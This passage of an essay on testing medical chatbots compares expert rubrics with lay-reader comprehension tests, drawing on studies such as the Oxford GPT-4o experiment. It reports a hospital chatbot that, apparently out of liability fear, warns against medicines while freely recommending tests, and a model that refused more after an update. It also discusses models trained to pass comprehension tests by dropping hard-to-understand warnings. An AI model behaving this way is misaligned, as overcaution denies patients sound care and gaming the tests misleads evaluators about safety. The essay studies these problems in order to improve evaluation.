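The models could identify a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but they mentioned one in only about 68% of their conversations with users. Users named one at most half as often as the chatbots did, or no more than about 34% of the time. Some of them may have named a condition the chatbot never mentioned, so probably fewer than half of the users who received a correct suggestion took it up.

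If people had described the scenarios perfectly but still taken up only half of the correct suggestions, about 48% would have named a relevant condition, roughly the same as the control group. If they had described the scenarios as they did but taken up every correct suggestion, about 69% would have named one. These are rough estimates, since a fuller description might also have led to a clearer answer.

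Much of the loss before the chatbot's suggestion came from information people left out. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found 16 in which the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In nine of those, the user never added more. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Leaving out one detail could make a chatbot's advice dangerous. In a scenario based on a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also mentioned that the headache had started suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised emergency care. The other did not, and GPT-4o advised lying down in a dark room. That person could have understood the reply and still died if the illness had been real, so a comprehension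 test on the reply would have missed the danger. An expert who saw only the conversation might also have missed it, unless they noticed that the chatbot should have asked how the headache began.

Lumley (2026), a biostatistician, points out that learning what to ask a non-specialist is an important part of a doctor's training, though he acknowledges that it may seem unfair to blame a chatbot for lacking information it never received. The chatbots also made their own mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia" in a message, although the country was not central to the scenario.

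Only the loss after the chatbot's suggestion can be a failure of reader understanding, and even this loss has other causes. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions. A person who reads that their symptoms could mean any of three illnesses and picks the wrong one may have understood the answer, because it may have given them no good reason to choose one illness over the others.

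For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 12 of the longer conversations from the experiment. One quality they looked for was structuring, which includes asking for essential information and explaining things in a way that suits the patient. Neither GPT-4o nor Llama 3 got a positive rating for structuring in any of their eight conversations. The longer conversations may be ones that had already gone badly, so these ratings may not be typical.

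One of the 12 shows how a chatbot can mention a plausible cause without drawing attention to it. The participant, playing a 26-year-old new mother, reported exhaustion and breathlessness, and the chatbot brought up angina and heart attacks. After she added that she had nearly fainted and looked pale, it listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar. Anaemia fits these symptoms well, but the chatbot listed it third and did not distinguish it from the other causes. When she asked whether her situation was urgent, the chatbot replied that answering would require a comprehensive understanding of her symptoms and medical history, but did not ask about either.

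*CARE-Bench* (2026) describes a similar problem in a reply to a user who feels dizzy. The reply combines self-care advice, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. Answering the questions would be the user's most useful next step, but they come at the end. An expert might approve each sentence even though the reader can't tell what to do first.

### Whether exams or simulated patients could have predicted this

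Testing 1,298 people is expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper methods would have given the same results. They started with 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They then compared each model's score on these questions with how well people did using that model on the matching scenario.

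The models' exam scores were higher than their users' results in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for dispositions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users were right. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so a developer could not allow for the gap by assuming it was always about the same size. The small numbers of questions may be partly responsible for the weak correlation. Only six questions concerned tinnitus, for example, so one lucky guess could have moved that score by 17 percentage points.

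The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients by instructing GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge. They gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Both figures are well above those for the human participants.

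For each model, the team also used linear regression to test whether scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were easy for people too. A coefficient of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people also tended to score 10 points higher. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the simulated scores did not help predict people's scores. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

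| Model consulted | Disposition | Relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The coefficients for dispositions make the simulation look somewhat worse than it was. A regression coefficient depends on how much the two sets of scores vary as well as on how closely they are related:

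coefficient = correlation × (spread of people's scores / spread of simulated scores)

In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients either all chose the right disposition or all chose the wrong one, so their scores were widely spread. If people's scores varied half as much as the simulated patients' scores, even a perfect correlation would give a coefficient of only 0.5, so 0.33 could reflect a fairly useful prediction.

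That doesn't explain the results for conditions, where the coefficients are close to zero. But each coefficient comes from just ten scenarios, and the intervals are wide enough to include a modest relationship. The lack of variation is also a problem in itself, because if a simulated patient gets a scenario right ten times out of ten, a developer can't tell that many real people would get it wrong.

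Researchers have since looked more closely at how well simulated patients imitate people. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026), participants tried to tell the responses of 44 simulated patients from human ones. They identified the simulated responses less accurately than chance, even though these were more formal and varied less in emotion. *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) found that simulated patients tend to be too polite, structured and medically coherent. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared newer models with human actors playing patients with respiratory problems. It found that the models reproduced the clinical content well but used too few fillers and hesitations.

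An orderly, coherent simulated patient seems less likely to forget that the headache came on suddenly. *VeriSim* (2026) tries to correct for this by adding communication problems to the simulation, and human evaluators rated its realism 4.05 out of 5 on average. But a simulated patient can sound human without making the mistakes that people make. To predict harm, it would have to leave out the same symptoms as real users and draw the same wrong conclusions from the replies. These four papers mostly measured how closely simulated patients resemble people, so they don't overturn the Oxford result.

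### Old models, invented illnesses and paid participants

All three models in the Oxford experiment date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but they are unsure whether people using them will do better too. Greater medical knowledge could improve accuracy in naming conditions by only about five points, because the old models already managed 94.9% alone. Any large improvement would have to come from models asking better questions and explaining their answers more clearly, and newer models may well be better at both. Greater knowledge could help much more with dispositions, which the old models often got wrong on their own.

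One of the researchers responds to this objection in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, saying that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. A recent triage test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's health product 60 written cases based on 30 scenarios. *CARE-Bench* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

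These are serious errors, but no lay people took part in that test, so it can't show whether users still struggle to describe their symptoms or interpret the replies. The figures are also disputed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) used rewritten versions of the cases and attributes part of the failure to the test's setup.

A Chinese trial comes closer to repeating the Oxford experiment with newer models. The trial, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025), enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. Each participant read one of 48 short cases, guessed the cause and the level of care needed, and then answered again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. Comparing the two answers shows whether the tool changed a person's mind for better or worse, which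 the Oxford design could not show. The registration doesn't include results.

The trial's rules for excluding people could favour the chatbot. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, the researchers excluded people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six minutes, but people in the search group only if they finished in under three. If people who hurry do worse, this would remove more weak answers from the DeepSeek group. The researchers also excluded anyone who answered "don't know", who may be the kind of reader the chatbot failed to help.

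*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a charity. Some discussed the decision with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but neither kind changed what they did with the money. This is not evidence about misunderstanding, because there is no correct amount to donate. It does suggest that how much people like a chatbot's advice is a poor guide to whether it affects their decisions.

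The illnesses in the Oxford experiment were invented, which could have biased the results in either direction. Real patients might describe their symptoms better than the participants did, because someone with stomach pain knows where it hurts without looking it up and has a strong reason to give a full account. They might also do worse, because they may be frightened or in pain and don't have the written description that participants could copy into the chatbot.

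Participants received £2.25 each, so some may not have tried very hard. This could explain part of the gap between people using the models and the models alone. It is a less convincing explanation for why chatbot users named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, who were paid the same. Low effort could explain that difference only if it hurt results more in a chatbot conversation than in a web search. That is possible, since a search for a few symptoms can lead straight to a well-organised page, while a chatbot's answer depends on what the user types.

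### Chatbots that ask questions first

A chatbot could help people who don't know what to tell it by asking them questions. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers tested this on the real symptoms of 13,917 Fitbit app users. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. Two worked through the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, and the other two chose their own questions.

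The main measure was whether the chatbot's five suggestions included the diagnosis a participant had received from a healthcare provider. The versions that asked questions were 27.6% more accurate, on average, than the one that left users to decide what information to give. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% when the model chose its own, but the difference was not significant. The benefit seems to come more from asking questions than from using a particular list of them.

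Only 1,228 participants, or about 9%, reported a diagnosis, and clinicians assessed 517 of these cases. People whose symptoms went away, or who wrongly decided not to see anyone, would mostly be missing from this group. Breda and Sunshine (2026) add in *SymptomAI*, an article about the study, that some participants may have drawn on years of experience with a chronic illness when describing their symptoms, which could make the chatbot's task easier.

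The study supports the view that much of the information the Oxford participants failed to convey could have been recovered. It doesn't address what they failed to take from the replies. A reader who sees five possible diagnoses still has to choose between them, and the researchers scored only the chatbot's list, not the user's beliefs or decisions.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), also from Google, describes how people react when a chatbot asks them questions. The researchers ran three rounds of interviews with 33 people, then an experiment with 130 others, all of whom asked about their own health. In the first round, eight of ten people preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns before answering. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

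In the second round, the chatbot gave an answer and asked questions in the same reply, and only one person in ten directly answered the questions. The replies were long and the questions didn't always appear in the same place, so people overlooked them or thought they were rhetorical. The researchers then moved the answer into a separate column, leaving only the questions in the main conversation.

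The final experiment compared this design with the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each participant used both, in random order. The new version asked specific questions in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for the ordinary one. When people wanted to know the cause of a symptom, they also had longer conversations with the new version, averaging 4.96 turns rather than 3.29. Participants found the new version more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference for which one to use in future.

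The two versions differed in layout as well as behaviour, so the experiment can't show how much the questions alone contributed. It also measured only people's opinions and the course of the conversation. The researchers told participants not to treat the replies as advice or act on them, and left the effect on care decisions to future work. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger study, with the company Included Health, to test conversational AI in actual care.

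### What people ask about cancer screening

In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI* (Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues, 2025), 300 lay people used ChatGPT, Gemini or Le Chat to find out about screening for breast or prostate cancer. Trained raters then scored the replies on two checklists, both covering the information a person needs to make an informed decision, such as how many people a test benefits and how many it harms.

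Without any help, participants got replies that earned about 17% of the possible points on one checklist and 13% on the other. Their messages had a median length of seven words. The second score is low partly because the instructions asked people to find out about screening in general. Two thirds of the points on that checklist depended on details of a specific test, such as mammography, which a broad question like "Tell me about breast cancer screening" might not produce. But a person at home could easily ask the same broad question.

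Half of the participants saw a short tip encouraging them to ask about the possible consequences of their medical options. The replies they got scored higher with all three chatbots, although the tip explained only 4–5% of the variation in scores. People with more education and more experience of chatbots also got better replies. But people who often used chatbots for health questions got worse ones, perhaps because they were in the habit of asking short, general questions, though the study can't confirm this.

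When the researchers wrote the messages themselves, the replies improved as the messages became more specific. But even with the best-informed messages, the replies from ChatGPT and Gemini earned less than half of the possible points. Lay people's questions therefore worsened answers that were already flawed. An expert who grades only replies to carefully written questions will probably overestimate the quality of the information most people get.

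These scores don't measure what anyone learned, but if a reply omits the number of deaths that screening prevents, readers can't learn it from that reply.

### Cautious advice in a Chinese hospital

Unlike the studies described so far, *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed people into the doctor's office to see whether a chatbot had changed their care. The month-long experiment covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. Before their appointments, randomly chosen patients were offered a chatbot that let them describe their symptoms and get personalised guidance. Other patients of the same doctors were not offered it. A further group of doctors saw only patients without the chatbot, so the researchers could check whether doctors in the first group changed how they treated their patients who weren't offered it.

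The chatbot was far more cautious about medicines than about tests. It gave a warning, for instance about side effects or the risks of self-medication, 87.6% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics and 90.8% of the time when it mentioned traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time.

Care shifted in the same direction. Among patients who were offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription was 4.6 percentage points lower than the usual 87%, and the share who had a diagnostic test was 2.7 points higher than the usual 23%. Total spending did not change. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so the effect on those who did must have been larger. If an unused offer had no effect, dividing by the share who used it gives an estimate:

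- prescriptions: 4.6 / 0.17 ≈ 27 points lower
- tests: 2.7 / 0.17 ≈ 16 points higher

These estimates apply to the kind of patient who chose to use the chatbot. Such patients were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital, and others might respond differently.

Experts who use a rubric to score one answer at a time are unlikely to notice an effect like this. A warning that an antibiotic has side effects is true, and a grader might well award points for it. Recommending a blood test can also be sensible in each individual case. Researchers can see the shift in care only by comparing large groups of patients. A comprehension test might also miss the problem, since patients could have understood the warnings correctly.

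Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution to its developers' fear of legal liability. Developers could be sued if the chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, while the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. This explanation is reasonable, and they point out that OpenAI's published guidelines list legal harm to the company among the things its models should avoid. But the experiment randomised access to the chatbot, not how cautious it was. A more neutral chatbot might also have reduced prescriptions by prompting patients to ask more questions.

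The changes occurred mostly among doctors who described themselves as open to patients' input, and were largely absent among those who stressed their own authority. Patients without the chatbot received much the same care whether or not their doctor also saw patients who had been offered it. In the months after the experiment, patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have tests, but the difference in prescriptions faded.

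Patients offered the chatbot reported being less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, but their doctors found them easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms. These findings come from surveys much smaller than the main experiment, and some of the estimates are imprecise. In the hospital's records, patients with access to the chatbot were about as likely as others to buy their medicines and complete their tests.

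It is unclear whether patients were better off. Doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions could be an improvement, but some patients may have gone without a medicine they needed. The extra tests may have found illnesses early or merely cost money. Patients who were offered the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but the difference was only marginally significant. They may have recovered sooner, gone elsewhere, or decided not to seek more care.

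## Whether reader testing should replace expert rubrics or be added to them

Few researchers propose replacing expert grading with reader testing, even though reader testing can reveal effects that expert grading might miss. Patients in the Chinese hospital, for example, had more diagnostic tests after using a chatbot whose advice an expert might have approved sentence by sentence. Researchers disagree mainly about which evidence should decide whether a chatbot is safe to release when the two methods give different results.

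### The case for letting reader outcomes decide

AI answers do harm only through the people who read them, so the most direct way to predict harm is to study readers. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about harms such as manipulation and over-reliance. An evaluator can see from the text that a reply uses manipulative language, but has to study people to find out whether it changed anyone's decision. The paper's main examples involve long-term use, such as months of conversation with an AI companion. The reasoning also applies to a single answer about dosing, because the text alone doesn't show whether a reader will misunderstand it.

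Bean and colleagues want developers, policymakers and regulators to make testing with real users a foundation for evaluating medical chatbots before public release. They would start with invented scenarios, as in the Oxford experiment, and move towards realistic conditions only once a model did well.

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, reach a similar recommendation from economics. They argue for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together, partly because testing AI alone encourages developers to build systems that replace people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* summarises the result of such a test as a function:

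Y = f(K, L)

Y is performance on the task, K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the person's performance without AI, and setting L to zero gives the AI's performance without a person. Comparing both with the joint result shows whether the AI helps. The Oxford experiment measured roughly these three quantities, so it could show that the models contained far more knowledge than their users learned from them. A rubric score measures only the AI's performance without a person.

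These researchers agree that a good expert score should no longer be enough for release, but none of them proposes doing without experts. Seven doctors wrote the scenarios and answer key for the Oxford experiment, and Haupt and Brynjolfsson ask for more centaur evaluations without calling for an end to other kinds.

### The case for keeping experts primary

Evaluators who rely on experts alone seldom defend the choice, perhaps because it is already normal practice. Farrow and colleagues call review by clinicians the gold standard, even though they found serious gaps in rubrics. The main argument for relying on experts alone is that lay readers often can't tell when an answer is false.

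In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 300 lay people to judge medical answers, in three experiments of about 100 people each. The answers came from doctors on a telemedicine website or from a language model, and four physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. Participants rated their understanding of the low-accuracy answers at 4.56 out of 5, compared with 4.53 for the high-accuracy answers and 4.32 for the doctors'. They were also inclined to follow the low-accuracy answers, which they found about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'.

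The "low accuracy" group could include an answer that one physician approved and the other three marked "maybe". Some participants may therefore have trusted answers that were doubtful rather than false.

Readers did better in another experiment. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about familiar problems such as heartburn and a child's fever. Between 11% and 36% of participants wrongly agreed that each of the five inaccurate replies was accurate, but at least 61% agreed that each of the ten accurate replies was. A developer who ranked the replies by the share of participants who believed them would have put all five inaccurate ones last.

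A panel of lay readers can therefore detect some false answers. But the test was fairly easy, and Denecke and Gabarron decided which replies were accurate without asking a clinician. Lay readers might know that chest pain needs attention, but they are unlikely to recognize that a drug's dose is slightly too high.

Experts can also notice what an answer leaves out. For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), attorneys who specialised in immigration, foreclosure and personal injury reviewed chatbot advice and found problems in all three areas. They judged some legally correct advice poor because it ignored dangers from current irregularities in the legal system. One attorney objected that a chatbot had asked an immigration client for sensitive information without the confidentiality a lawyer would provide. A client could understand that conversation without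 realising the risk.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who represent themselves in court are both the most likely to ask questions in ways that produce errors and the least able to detect those errors. This is a good reason for lawyers to check the answers. But the paper also criticises legal benchmarks for assuming that the user is a lawyer, so a lawyer's approval of a reply to a well-written question may be weak evidence that the AI is safe for someone without a lawyer.

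Reader tests also depend on experts, who have to decide what readers should understand in order to write the answer keys. But this doesn't show that experts can judge, without asking readers, whether readers have understood it.

### The case for using both

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, propose three levels of testing:

1. Every model takes cheap tests on its own, to check its basic abilities.
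2. Developers use substitutes for real users, such as simulated ones, while they improve how the system works with people.
3. Real participants test systems that are close to release.

The evidence best supports adding reader testing to expert rubrics, because experts and readers miss different things. Pharmacists can recognise a dangerous dose that most lay readers would accept, and testing with readers can reveal misunderstandings that experts rarely predict.

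A developer that uses both expert rubrics and reader testing needs a rule for when the results conflict. If the developer averaged the two scores, an answer with a dangerous dose could pass because it was clearly written. It would be safer to let either test block release, but useful answers would then be more likely to fail, and people who can't get them may turn to something worse. The standard should therefore depend partly on what people would do without the chatbot, which is why a comparison group matters.

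Some evaluators try to account for the reader in an expert rubric. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), one clinical criterion is whether health information is safe if the user believes it and acts on it. This is better than asking only whether the information is true. But it assumes that users understand what the answer says, and a patient might think "negative margins" means there was never any cancer.

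### Whether reader tests can keep up with new models

Developers update models often, so a careful study of readers can take longer than the model it tests stays in use. The three models in the Oxford experiment were out of date before the team published its results.

For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of how AI affects people's performance. One expert's team found that a model began refusing more requests after a mid-study update. Another pointed out that journal reviewers may ask about a newer model, but researchers can't just rerun a trial as they would a benchmark, because they would need new participants.

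The cost of participants is a weaker objection. Denecke and Gabarron recruited 115 people in two days for 1,500 Swiss francs, or about 13 francs each, and the Oxford team paid its participants roughly £2,900 in total. Neither figure includes the researchers' time. The people who are cheapest to recruit may also be the wrong people to test. Only six of Denecke and Gabarron's participants said they lacked confidence in understanding health information, and finding people who struggle to read would probably cost more than posting a survey online.

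Developers could save money by reserving large studies for major releases and the most dangerous topics. They could also guarantee researchers access to a fixed version of a model throughout a study, as some experts suggested to Paskov and colleagues. If a company releases a new model to some users before others, researchers can compare the two groups without recruiting participants.

Simulated users can help with smaller updates. *SIM-UT* (2026) used them to test health chatbots in South Africa and Kenya, and clinicians reviewed the definitions of a good reply. One test checked whether the Kenyan chatbot still urged a pregnant woman to get help for warning signs when the simulated user played them down. Failing this test would be worrying, because a frightened or distracted person might describe the same symptoms less clearly. Passing would be much weaker evidence of safety, because simulated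 patients did better than real people in the Oxford experiment, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion and the diversity of real users. They recommend using simulated users only for early screening.

### Whose understanding counts

A high average can hide a group that understands very little. In the 2003 US survey, 14% of adults were at the lowest level of health literacy. Suppose that 60% of this group understand a warning, compared with 95% of everyone else:

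0.14 × 0.60 + 0.86 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90

The warning would meet a 90% target even though two in five of the weakest readers misunderstood it. Ibrahim and colleagues criticise current AI evaluations for assuming a "universal" user, and researchers make the same mistake if they report only an average comprehension score.

The obvious remedy is to set a minimum for each group, but there are many possible groups. A developer could divide readers by literacy, age, first language, eyesight and illness, and then by combinations of these. With 300 people in each of ten groups, the test would need 3,000 readers. A good answer would also be more likely to fail by chance. If it had a 5% chance of failing in each group, and the results were independent, the chance of failing in at least one would be:

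1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Developers can avoid most of this by choosing a few groups in advance, based on the harm they want to prevent. For an answer about dosing, these might be people with limited health literacy and people who already take another medicine with the same ingredient. Simulated users are a poor way to save money here because, according to evidence cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, simulations misrepresent marginalised groups and make their members seem too alike.

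### Training a model to pass the test

If developers train a model to raise comprehension scores, it may learn to leave out whatever is hard to understand. Nearly everyone could repeat an answer that says only "Take two tablets," but that answer omits the exception a person with liver disease needs to know about.

The best protection is for experts to write the answer key from the medical evidence before the model writes its answer. The key could include a question about a person with liver disease, which readers would probably get wrong if the model's answer never mentioned that exception. The developer would also need to keep the questions out of the training data and change them regularly. Even then, the model could leave out any warning the questions didn't cover.

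Rubrics have a similar weakness. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which training a model on rubric scores made its answers more complete but less factually accurate. A rubric tends to reward adding a qualification, while a comprehension test may reward leaving it out, so using both could limit each one's bad effects, although this would need testing.

Developers might also train a model on a sign of understanding that is easier to measure, such as whether users stop asking questions. Users might stop because they understood or because they gave up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that researchers need to check what such a signal measures before anyone trains a model on it.

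### Readers who understand and still decline

Some decisions have no single right answer. A man could read an accurate explanation of prostate cancer screening, understand it fully and decide against the test because he fears unnecessary treatment. If researchers had marked screening as the correct choice, they would count his decision as wrong. They would also reward a chatbot for persuading people to get screened, whether or not it helped them understand.

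This objection is weaker for the Oxford scenarios, where someone with a brain haemorrhage plainly needed an ambulance. It matters more for screening, many long-term medicines, and questions such as whether to settle a court case.

Researchers can ask people for the reasons behind their decisions. If a man declines a test because he thinks it causes cancer, the explanation has failed, but it has worked if he correctly describes the benefits and harms and gives more weight to the harms. For choices like these, comprehension is a better measure of an answer's safety than the decision.

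Another possible measure that Ibrahim and colleagues list is the Decision Regret Scale, a questionnaire about whether people regret a choice they made. It allows for differences in what people value, but regret depends partly on luck. A well-informed man who declined screening may regret it if he later develops cancer, while someone who misunderstood the information but stayed healthy may have no regrets.

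### Who is responsible for a misreading

The misbranding rule in US drug law makes companies responsible for wording that ordinary people are unlikely to understand. The law therefore doesn't fully accept a defence that a developer might offer, that its answer was correct and the reader should have taken more care.

The legal position is less clear for AI. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of how Reddit users check AI legal advice, reports that the legal status of such advice and the division of liability among providers remain uncertain. It also suggests that focusing on whether a post seems authentic may distract people from whether the advice is legally accurate. A developer that leaves the checking to its users may therefore be relying on checks that many of them don't make.

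Disclaimers don't reliably solve the problem either. Denecke and Gabarron found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, but their scenarios differed in other ways, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the disclaimers.

Reader testing could change who is to blame for a misunderstanding. If a test shows that 20% of readers misunderstand a warning, the developer can hardly claim that later misunderstandings were unforeseeable. This is an argument for testing, but it also gives a cautious company a reason not to test. Regulators could remove that incentive by requiring every company to test.

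A pass mark also affects who is responsible when a reader misunderstands and is harmed. A regulator that requires 95% of readers to understand a message accepts that some of the other 5% may come to harm. That may be reasonable for a storage instruction but not for a warning about a fatal dose.

### How many readers it takes to rule out a rare harm

The worst misreadings may be very rare, and this is the most serious practical limit on reader testing. Suppose that a researcher tests *n* readers and none of them misunderstands the answer dangerously. If the true rate of dangerous misreading is *p*, and readers are independent, the chance of this result is:

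(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, a researcher would need about 3,000 readers and not one dangerous misreading. With one such misreading, the number rises to roughly 4,700. (This is a one-sided bound. The two-sided intervals used earlier for drug labels would replace the 3 with about 3.7.)

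| Readers tested, none of whom misreads dangerously | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Chance that the test misses a 1 in 1,000 misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 98% |
| 110 | 2.7% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The second row is typical of current research. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

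A popular chatbot would still be very harmful if 1 in 1,000 users dangerously misunderstood its answers. According to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a medical journal editorial, OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean more than 230,000 dangerous misunderstandings a week. Ruling out a rate as high as 1 in 100,000 would require testing about 300,000 readers.

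The bound is also weaker for each subgroup. If 14% of the 3,000 readers had very low health literacy, that subgroup would contain 420 people. A perfect result among them would rule out only rates above about 0.7%, or one person in 140.

An expert has a large advantage when the danger is in the text itself. If an answer recommends ten times the safe dose, a pharmacist may catch it in one reading, but only if the pharmacist reads that answer. When a chatbot writes a new answer each time, showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 contain a lethal dose requires a pharmacist to check about 3,000 answers and find no lethal doses, or about 3,300 if the pharmacist catches only 90% of such errors.

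Researchers can sometimes find a rare misreading by recruiting the people most likely to make it. If they suspect that people will count a cold remedy separately from their painkillers, they can recruit people who take both and ask them about it. A few dozen interviews might reveal a misreading that is common in this group but too rare to appear in a general sample. This method tests for dangers that someone has already thought of, so it can't set an upper limit on the risk from others.

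### A combined procedure for a paracetamol answer

The procedure below is an illustration with invented thresholds, and no organisation uses it as a standard. An adult with toothache asks a chatbot how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets they can take. The usual UK advice for adults is one or two tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, with no more than eight in 24 hours. An overdose can cause fatal liver damage, and many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol. To make testing practical, the developer gives the chatbot fixed wording for the dose and warnings and lets it write the rest.

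| Stage | What the developer does | What stops release |
|---|---|---|
| Expert check | Two pharmacists check the fixed wording, then review 3,000 complete answers with the help of software | Any error in the fixed wording, or any complete answer that allows too high a dose |
| Reader test | 300 people with adequate health literacy and 300 with limited health literacy answer questions on five key messages | Fewer than 281 correct answers in either group on any message, or any reader who would take 12 or more tablets in a day |
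| Monitoring in use | A random 5% of users get the new version first, and the chatbot asks them the next day how many tablets they took | More people exceed the limit than with the old version, or investigators trace an overdose to the answer |

The pharmacists come first because they can spot a wrong dose at once. Readers might also expose the error, but only after the developer had paid 600 of them. Complete answers also need review because the chatbot might add a sentence that contradicts the fixed wording.

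Before the second stage, the pharmacists choose the messages that every reader needs to understand:

- the most tablets to take at one time
- the shortest gap between doses
- the most tablets to take in 24 hours
- the danger of adding another product that contains paracetamol
- the need to get help immediately after taking too many, even without symptoms

The questions test whether readers can apply these messages. In one example, Sam took two tablets at 8 am, noon, 4 pm and 8 pm, and still has a toothache at midnight. The interviewer asks whether Sam can take two more. Four hours have passed, so a reader who understood only the gap between doses would say yes. The correct answer is no, because Sam has already had eight tablets in 24 hours. The interviewer also asks readers to explain their answers, to catch lucky guesses.

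Each group of 300 must give at least 281 correct answers, a threshold taken from the earlier drug-label calculation for a 90% target. Suppose that 297 of the people with adequate health literacy understand the warning about cold remedies, but only 264 of the others do. Together they score 561 out of 600, or 93.5%, which would meet the 90% target even after allowing for sampling error. The answer still fails because the second group falls short of 281. The developer might replace "Do not take with other products containing paracetamol" with an instruction to check the packet of any cold or flu remedy, and then test the new wording on different people.

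A reader who would take 12 tablets a day might have misunderstood the answer or might not have been paying attention. An interviewer should find out which before the developer rewrites or releases the answer. Even if none of the 600 readers makes such a mistake, the test can rule out only rates above about 1 in 200, so the procedure needs a third stage.

Monitoring needs a comparison group because some people with severe toothache will take too many tablets whatever they read. If 2% of people exceed the limit with the old version and 3% with the new one, the developer would need about 3,800 replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The most seriously harmed people may never reply, so the developer should also ask poison centres and hospitals to report cases. If investigators trace even one overdose to the wording, the developer should withdraw it without waiting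 for a statistically significant difference.

The procedure would be far too expensive to use on every question. It makes most sense for a small number of common questions where a mistake could kill someone. For the rest, a developer would have to rely on cheaper checks and accept more uncertainty.

### What regulators and developers now require

No regulator appears to require general-purpose chatbots to pass a comprehension test with lay readers before release, and no major developer appears to require this of its own chatbots. Google has tested health chatbots on thousands of people, but as research. The EU's rules on package leaflets would still apply to AI-written leaflets, because they concern the leaflet and not how a company drafted it.

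The closest U.S. requirements are for medical devices. They don't usually cover general-purpose chatbots, because the makers don't market them for diagnosis or treatment. In May 2026 the FDA announced final guidance on what device makers should submit about human factors, meaning how people use a device and what mistakes they make. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026), whether a company should submit user test results depends on how complex the device's interface is, how people have used it before and how well the company already controls the risks.

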